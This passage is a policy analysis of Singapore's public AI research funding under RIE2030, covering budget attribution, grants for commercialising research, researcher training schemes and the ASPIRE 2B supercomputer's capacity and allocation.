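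These are gains at one stage of a long process. A new material also has to go through validation, process development and trials in a factory. If the faster stage takes up a share $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If making and testing samples takes 30% of a ten-year project, a 25-fold speedup at that stage cuts the project to 7.1 years. A 400-fold speedup cuts it to 7.0, so going beyond 25-fold saves almost no time.

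The formula leaves out the benefit of a wider search. A laboratory that tests 470 alloys a day may find a better alloy, which could be worth more than the time saved. But the value of MARVEL-AI will depend mostly on the later stages, so it would be useful for A*STAR to publish how many of its materials reach a factory.

The Foundry and MARVEL-AI both work on alloys and semiconductors. Both would benefit from recording their experiments in the same format, so that A*STAR, for example, could avoid repeating a recipe that had already failed at NUS.

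### SIMFONI

SIMFONI, the Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model, adapts general AI models to Singapore's hospitals using local clinical data and treatment guidelines. The RIE2030 Plan includes no budget or test results for it.

Dementia shows why local data matters. Vascular dementia, which results from poor blood flow to the brain, accounts for nearly half of cases in Singapore, about twice the proportion in Western countries. Suppose a scan shows a sign that is twice as common in vascular dementia as in other types. A model trained on Western patients might start with a 25% chance that the dementia is vascular, or odds of 1 to 3. The sign doubles the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%. A model that starts from Singapore's rate of about 50% has odds of 1 to 1, which double to 2 to 1, or 67%, so it could lead a doctor to a different conclusion from the same scan.

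Developers can correct a single known difference like this without retraining a model. Adapting the model with local records is more useful for differences that nobody has listed, such as the abbreviations doctors use or the drugs they usually try first. But the model may also learn outdated local habits, so tests should compare SIMFONI's output with what happened to patients as well as with what their doctors decided.

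### Whose money it is

Announcements about these programmes make the S$1 billion look larger or smaller depending on which of them a reader includes.

| Programme | Amount | Budget that pays | Part of the S$1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Applied AI programmes | Not published | NAIRD Plan, through the SNDE Domain | Yes |
| AI for Science, including the Foundry | S$120 million | Core funding for universities and A*STAR, RIE2025 | Unclear, probably not |
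| MARVEL-AI | S$150 million at first | RIE2030, exact part not published | Unclear, no known link |
| SIMFONI | Not published | Health Domain, RIE2025 | No |
| Transport research | S$800 million | Manufacturing, Trade and Connectivity Domain, RIE2030 | No |

AI for Science is the hardest to classify, because the RIE2030 Plan is inconsistent about whether it belongs to the NAIRD Plan. The original S$120 million is probably outside the S$1 billion, because the budget notes list AI for Science and the NAIRD Plan separately and are the better guide to funding. The government also intends to expand AI for Science under RIE2030, and the NAIRD Plan could well fund that expansion.

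Subhani says RIE2030 funds MARVEL-AI, while Cher describes the investment as part of the AI Missions. The government had promised extra money for the Missions as needed, so it may have used its reserve or the manufacturing budget. MARVEL-AI and AI for Science together total S$270 million, equal to more than a quarter of the NAIRD plan, but most of that is probably not NAIRD spending.

### From research to businesses

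Singapore has found it easier to produce good research than to build companies on it. Public institutions have licensed or sold only about a fifth of their patents from the past ten years, according to the National Research Foundation's *Patents Filed for Projects under Research, Innovation and Enterprise Plans*.

The record is better by other measures. Companies' research spending in Singapore rose 64% between 2018 and 2023, according to the RIE2025 report (cited in EDB, 2026). In the report's foreword, Heng Swee Keat, chairman of the National Research Foundation, partly credited partnerships with public institutions for attracting such investment. During RIE2025, the number of local biomedical technology companies grew from 320 to about 500, and they raised more than US$3.2 billion. Some research is also valuable without leading to a start-up. Between 2021 and 2024, 251 findings from the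 health Domain led to new or updated clinical guidelines, practices or policies.

The government names three obstacles: many researchers have little interest or training in business, start-ups can't find enough experienced executives, and venture capital has become scarcer. Investors made 134 deals with Singapore's advanced technology start-ups in 2023 but only 91 in 2025, so fewer young companies shared the money, although the total stayed above US$1 billion.

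AI does little to solve any of these problems. Industry leaders told CNA in October that turning innovations into successful businesses was still difficult, even as AI sped up discovery and product development (*From lab breakthroughs to new businesses*, 2026). Faster discovery could even leave more discoveries waiting for commercial evaluation, since a laboratory that finds ten promising materials a year instead of one needs ten times as many people who can judge which ones customers would buy.

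An earlier response was the Graduate Research Innovation Programme, which NUS and NTU run with support from the National Research Foundation (NRF). It gives research teams industry mentors and aims to train up to 300 start-up teams by 2028 and produce more than 150 new companies by 2030, according to the NRF's *GOH speech at 12th LKYGBPC Closing Ceremony*. Those are targets for starting companies, but how many survive and how many customers they find will matter more.

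The Research Translation Grant of August 2026 funds work at the stage before a company can attract investors (CNA's *Singapore steps up efforts to turn research into real-world impact* (2026)). The fund has S$300 million, and a project can receive up to S$2 million, or S$3 million with the backing of a selected venture builder, according to BritCham's *New $300m grant to fund nascent technologies in Singapore under RIE2030*. Venture builders, which are firms that help create companies, will advise the researchers and introduce them to investors. If every project received its maximum award, the fund could support 100 to 150 projects. The grant is separate from the NAIRD Plan but open to all fields, so a team with NAIRD funding could apply.

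The case for such a grant is that investors avoid technology they can't yet test. A university prototype may work once, for the student who built it, and nobody can earn a normal return by paying to find out whether it works in general. The objection is that investors sometimes stay away for good reason, and then the public pays to develop a product nobody wants. Venture builders reduce this risk if they put in their own money or lose something when a project fails. If they earn fees whether or not a project succeeds, they have little reason to stop a weak one.

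American evidence supports starting with small grants. In 2017 the economist Sabrina Howell compared companies that narrowly won research grants from the US energy department with companies that narrowly missed them. A first grant of US$150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital, mainly by paying for a prototype. Later grants of US$1 million had little effect. The NRF could therefore give each team a few hundred thousand dollars to build and test a prototype, and release the rest of the S$2 million only when a possible customer has tried it.

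## Researchers and computing power

The third part of the NAIRD Plan pays to train and recruit researchers who can use the prototype grants. The government funds its main research supercomputers through a separate investment.

### Support at each stage of a career

The table lists the main schemes open to AI researchers. Most of the NRF awards cover every field and probably draw on RIE2030's S$3.5 billion for talent instead of the S$1 billion for AI.

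| Stage | Scheme | Support | Recipients in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | International Olympiad training | Coaching by NTU and AI Singapore staff | Gold medals in 2024 and 2025 |
| Bachelor's and master's | AI Accelerated Masters Programme | Up to S$2,000 a month, then up to S$3,500 a month and tuition | Not published |
| Doctorate | AI Singapore PhD Fellowship | Tuition and up to S$6,700 a month for up to four years | More than 60 |
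| After the doctorate | NRF Postdoctoral Award | Salary for up to four years of independent research | Not published |
| Faculty | NRF Fellowships and Investigatorships in AI | Research funding for about five years | Four since 2020 |
| Professors based abroad | AI Visiting Professorship | Joint research with a team in Singapore | Nine since 2024 |

AI Singapore (2026) set the master's allowances for students entering in August 2026. The doctoral amounts come from a jobs site, AcademicJobs, and are less certain. Singaporeans receive the highest doctoral rate. Foreign students receive up to S$6,300 and must complete two years of service after graduating.

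Teo wants the scholarships to prepare students for competitive posts at "top institutions", many of which are abroad. A student who went from NUS to a professorship in California would meet that aim but would not work in a Singaporean laboratory. The service requirement keeps some foreign graduates in the country, but only for two years.

AI Singapore's fellows are a small share of Singapore's doctoral students. The country's universities have about 6,000 doctoral students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the government supports around 90% of them through subsidies and stipends. During RIE2025, 150 people also received other scholarships and awards for AI-related training or research, according to the government. The education ministry will fund more doctoral students under RIE2030.

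The years just after a doctorate are a weak point in most countries, because young scientists often move between short contracts while companies offer them permanent jobs. The NRF Postdoctoral Award gives them more time, and the Singapore government expects those who do well to be strong candidates for faculty posts. NTU's Eric and Wendy Schmidt AI in Science Postdoctoral Fellowship, which is supported by a private philanthropy, lasts up to two years and requires at least one AI course a year, so it trains the "bilingual" researchers the government wants.

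### How a visiting professorship works

The AI Visiting Professorship lets a researcher keep a post abroad while working with a team in Singapore. The professor must spend at least 20% of their time on the collaboration and name a local researcher to anchor it, as Malay Mail (2024) reported at the launch. The government also encourages professors to supervise students in Singapore. It planned a pilot group of five professors, had made eight awards by January 2026, and reported nine in August.

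Koh Pang Wei, who works on language models at the University of Washington in Seattle, holds one of these awards. His project includes the protein-design models that Gregory Lau, the NUS doctoral student, is helping to build. Such work needs expertise in proteins, in training large models and in extracting usable information from scientific papers. Few university groups have all three.

Lau worked in the Seattle laboratory from September to December 2025. In the Straits Times report on the JTC website, he said he had learned about each of these subjects and how such a mixed team works together. He can share that experience with other students at NUS. Through the professorship, a student went to the expert for a few months, which is much easier than persuading the expert to move to Singapore permanently.

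Nine professors each giving the minimum 20% of their time provide the equivalent of 1.8 full-time researchers. That is very little labour, so the scheme's value has to come from contacts and training. NUS Computing (2026) announced in March that six NUS computer scientists had received grants under the scheme, with partners from Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere. One of the groups involved, the NUS language-processing group WING, says it is working with Diyi Yang of Stanford on models that understand social situations. Unless several of the six share a grant, NUS takes part in most of the projects, and the benefits may spread slowly to other institutions.

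### How strong is Singapore's AI research?

Teo said in January that Singapore's universities produce "a commendable share" of the papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and AAAI, three of the main AI conferences, but gave no number. Any count would depend on how countries share credit for joint papers. If one of a paper's four authors works at NUS and the others work abroad, Singapore could claim the whole paper or a quarter of it. Counting whole papers favours countries whose researchers collaborate widely abroad, as Singapore's do.

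The RIE2025 report has better figures for research as a whole:

| Measure, all fields | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers per 1,000 people in the labour force | 10.7 (2018) | 12.8 (2023) |
| Research and development jobs in companies | 24,466 (2018) | 32,509 (2023) |
| Researchers on Clarivate's highly cited list | 81 (2020) | 86 (2025) |
| Scientists on the Stanford/Elsevier top 2% list | 967 (2020) | 1,363 (2025) |
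| Share of papers among the world's 10% most cited | about 20% (2020) | 20.2% (2025) |

Singapore increased its number of researchers without lowering the average impact of their papers. The number of Singapore's researchers on the top 2% list also grew, but so did the worldwide list.

In the 2026 QS subject rankings, NUS came fourth in the world for computer science and NTU ninth. QS relies heavily on surveys of academics and employers, and computer science is much broader than AI. A high rank helps a university recruit, but it does not show whether its AI researchers are solving important problems. Citation lists are also a weak measure, because a professor who moves to Singapore brings a reputation earned elsewhere. A university can rise in them by hiring a professor who has not yet done any work there.

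Singapore has no good public count of AI researchers. NAIS 2.0 set a goal of 15,000 AI practitioners, but most practitioners build or run systems rather than do research. The government's figures also don't show how many AI researchers trained abroad, or where those with Singaporean doctorates now work. Residents held more than 70% of the company research jobs in the table, but "residents" includes permanent residents, who may have trained anywhere. Universities could fill much of this gap by publishing where each year's AI doctoral graduates work one and five years later.

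### Company laboratories as rivals and employers

Google DeepMind decided in 2025 to expand in Singapore, and Teo said in January that its team was "filling out well". OpenAI and Nvidia have since announced laboratories there. Teo presented the government's efforts to attract such companies as part of its plan for talent, although the companies will recruit from the same small group of people as the new research centres.

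Universities cannot match the highest salaries in industry. In June 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of US$100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, and Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate. One bonus of that size would equal about an eighth of the NAIRD Plan's budget. Most researchers will never receive such an offer, but the best candidates to direct a research centre might.

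The best evidence on AI researchers moving from universities to industry comes from North America. In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70% of new AI PhDs there went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left a university for industry, its students founded fewer AI start-ups. The second finding is more worrying for Singapore, because it suggests that when a professor leaves, many students miss out on what they would have learned.

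The case for company laboratories depends on what graduates would otherwise do. Yi Tay took both his degrees at NTU and now helps lead the training of Google's Gemini models from Singapore. If Google had no research team there, Tay might well be doing the same job in California. A new laboratory might hire 20 people, of whom 15 would otherwise have left the country and five would have worked at a university. Singapore would then have 15 more researchers, but its universities would have five fewer teachers.

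The value of that exchange depends on how much of their expertise the 20 people pass on by publishing, supervising students or founding companies. A laboratory that keeps its work secret may contribute little beyond salaries and taxes. The Industrial Postgraduate Programme already links companies and universities by supporting doctoral students who train partly in companies. Part-time university posts for company researchers would be another link, and would cost much less than trying to outbid Google.

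Some researchers who leave Singapore also come back. Yeo Yee Chia won an NRF Fellowship in 2008, worked on new generations of chips at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and returned to help lead A*STAR. His case may not be typical, because the government chose it for its report as a success, and chip research moves more slowly than AI research. But his time away gave Singapore experience that he could not have gained at a university.

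### The ASPIRE 2B supercomputer

Researchers who stay in public institutions gained a much larger supercomputer on 8 June 2026, when Teo opened ASPIRE 2B at NTU. The National Supercomputing Centre (NSCC), which the NRF funds and A*STAR hosts, runs the machine. It has 1,536 Nvidia H200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations, and 184,320 conventional processor cores, according to NSCC Singapore's *Singapore Launches Next-Generation Supercomputer to Scale AI* (2026). The older national machines had 672 GPUs between them, all of earlier types, according to NSCC Singapore's *A Guide to HPC Resource Estimation For 6th Call for Projects* (2025).

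ASPIRE 2B can reach 115 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a quadrillion calculations a second), about four times as much as the older machines combined. The GPU part ranked 44th on the June 2026 TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to NSCC Singapore's *NSCC's ASPIRE 2B Debuts at Rank 44 and 184 on TOP500 List* (2026). The RIE2030 Plan puts national capacity at just over 30 petaFLOPS, but that figure seems to leave out ASPIRE 2B.

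The headline figure understates ASPIRE 2B's capacity for AI. Its H200 GPUs account for 103 petaFLOPS, or 67 trillion calculations a second each, which is Nvidia's rating for 64-bit numbers. Climate models often need that precision, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An H200 can do almost 15 times as many calculations a second at 16 bits, which gives ASPIRE 2B a theoretical peak of about 1,500 petaFLOPS.

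More than 9,000 public researchers may use it, as the journalist Koh (2026), in *Singapore launches new AI supercomputer to boost climate, healthcare research*, reported. They work in every field, and the machine's first large projects include weather forecasting as well as SIMFONI and MERaLiON. Running all year without a break, it provides

$$1{,}536 \times 24 \times 365 \approx 13.5 \text{ million}$$

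card-hours, each of which is one GPU for one hour. An equal split would give each researcher about 1,500 card-hours a year, or one GPU for two months.

### Who gets time on it

NSCC Singapore's *Strategic Resource Allocation Policy, Pricing & FAQ* (2026) allocates 70% of GPU time on ASPIRE 2B to projects with RIE funding, which should include those under the NAIRD Plan. Universities and other institutions receive 20% for their own priorities, including young researchers' first projects, and the remaining 10% is for work without RIE funding.

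A committee ranks the RIE projects by national importance, by whether they can make good use of at least four GPUs at a time, and by how accurately the researchers have predicted their needs in the past. A successful team gets everything it asked for until its project ends. If the team uses less than half of its allocation over six months, NSCC can take back the rest. NSCC Singapore's *NSCC Calls for Projects* (2026) gives 2 January 2027 as the provisional start for the next group of projects.

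RIE projects pay S$1.41 per hour for each H200 card. AI Singapore's *AI Research Grant Call* (2024) offered up to S$1 million over three years, including overheads of 30% of direct costs. That leaves about S$770,000 for the direct costs themselves. A team that spent a quarter of this on computing could run about five H200s continuously for three years, just above the minimum of four.

The fees create another way to count public money twice. In 2024 the NRF announced S$270 million for supercomputing, which includes funding for ASPIRE 2B. When a NAIRD project pays NSCC, the government uses a second budget to pay for time on a machine it has already bought. The sums are modest, since fees for the whole machine would total about S$19 million a year at the RIE price.

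NSCC argues in CNA's *Supercomputers alone won't speed up discoveries without trained researchers, says NSCC chief* (2026) that the machine needs trained users to reach its full potential. Part of the S$270 million went to training 1,000 specialists. But NSCC also says demand is too high for it to meet every request, so the number of machines is also a limit.

A project can be short of both researchers and computing power. A badly written program may leave a GPU waiting for data most of the time, and that waiting still counts against the project's allotted hours. If an engineer doubles the program's speed, the effect is the same as giving the team twice as many GPUs. NSCC helps researchers make such improvements. It reserves 2.5% of time on the older machines for user training but none on ASPIRE 2B, which is sensible because beginners can learn on slower chips.

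### Compared with company clusters

In January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI said its two Colossus data centres had the equivalent of more than a million H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. Counting the two chips as equal, xAI had about 650 times the computing power of ASPIRE 2B. xAI would not normally use all its GPUs for a single training run, but ASPIRE 2B also has to serve many projects at once.

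Published training runs show more precisely what ASPIRE 2B could do. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training of its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, and Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s for the largest Llama 3.1 model. In the table, an hour on either chip counts as an hour on an H200.

| Training run | Card-hours | Share of a year on ASPIRE 2B | Cost at S$1.41 an hour |
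|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION version 4.8, continued pre-training of both models | 9,600 | 0.07% | S$14,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, from scratch | 2.79 million | 21% | S$3.9 million |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, from scratch | 30.84 million | 229% | S$43 million |

Singapore could therefore train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about 11 weeks if every other project stopped. DeepSeek's figure excludes its earlier experiments, and a Singaporean team would need to run many of its own. Both models date from 2024, and the leading companies have moved well beyond them. By contrast, ASPIRE 2B could complete SEA-LION's continued pre-training in less than seven hours.

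### Which research suits a public laboratory

The cost of testing a new training method rises steeply with the size of the model. Training takes about $6N$ calculations per token. If researchers use 20 tokens for each of the model's $N$ parameters, a common rule of thumb, the total is

$$6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes about 84 hours on one H200 running at 40% of its peak speed, and costs S$120. A doctoral student could try a hundred variations for S$12,000. Training a single model with 70 billion parameters costs 4,900 times as much as training one with 1 billion, or about S$580,000, which is more than half of AI Singapore's largest 2024 grant.

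Public researchers can afford to explore many ideas on small models, but they can rarely check whether the best ideas work on large models, and some won't. A company could run that check, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information is already looking for joint projects with Google DeepMind. Any such agreement should let the university publish negative results, since other groups would otherwise waste money on the same idea.

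Studying a trained model takes much less computing power than training one. Eight H200 GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek's R1 at 8 bits per parameter, so a university group can run its own tests on an open model of that size. The group would need the company's help to find out what a closed model's training data contained or how a behaviour developed during training.

AI for science is another good fit. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about 11 days. The system depended on protein structures that scientists around the world had measured and published over decades, and on unusually good ideas about how to use them. Singapore has sequenced the genomes of 100,000 residents from its different ethnic groups. A laboratory with data like that may have a better chance of an important result than one trying to build a slightly smaller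 version of a commercial chatbot.

### When AI systems do part of the research

NSCC expects researchers to use ASPIRE 2B for AI agents that help run a project from the first idea to the laboratory test. Agents can already write code, run experiments and analyse the results with little supervision, so a project needs fewer people for routine work. They may also ease the shortage of trained users, because an agent can rewrite a slow program to make better use of a GPU.

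Demand for computing, by contrast, is likely to rise. A student who runs one three-hour experiment on eight GPUs each working day uses 6,000 GPU-hours in a year of 250 working days, at a cost of about S$8,500. If agents let the same student run ten experiments a day, the cost rises to about S$85,000, slightly more than the top annual doctoral allowance. If 1,000 of the 9,000 eligible researchers worked this way, they would need more than four times ASPIRE 2B's total capacity.

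The agents also need computing power. A university can run an open model on its own GPUs, which leaves fewer for experiments, or pay a company to use a stronger model. If it pays, some of Singapore's research money will go to foreign AI companies, and a change in their prices or rules could interrupt a project.

More experiments also mean more false results. If 5% of useless ideas look successful by chance, a student who tests 250 of them in a year will get about 12 false successes. Testing 2,500 would produce about 125, and someone has to separate them from the real ones. Agents can rerun the experiments, but they may make the same mistake again, such as accidentally including test questions in the training data. Experienced researchers may therefore become more valuable as routine work becomes cheaper.

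That is a problem for the talent schemes, because students have usually gained this experience by doing the routine work. A doctoral student who starts a four-year course in August 2027 will finish in 2031, after the NAIRD money is due to end, and nobody can say which tasks will still need a person by then. Supervisors could have students run some experiments without an agent, and judge them partly on the errors they find in an agent's work. The funding agencies could help by letting teams move money between salaries and computing during a grant, since a split that looks right in 2027 may be badly wrong two years later.
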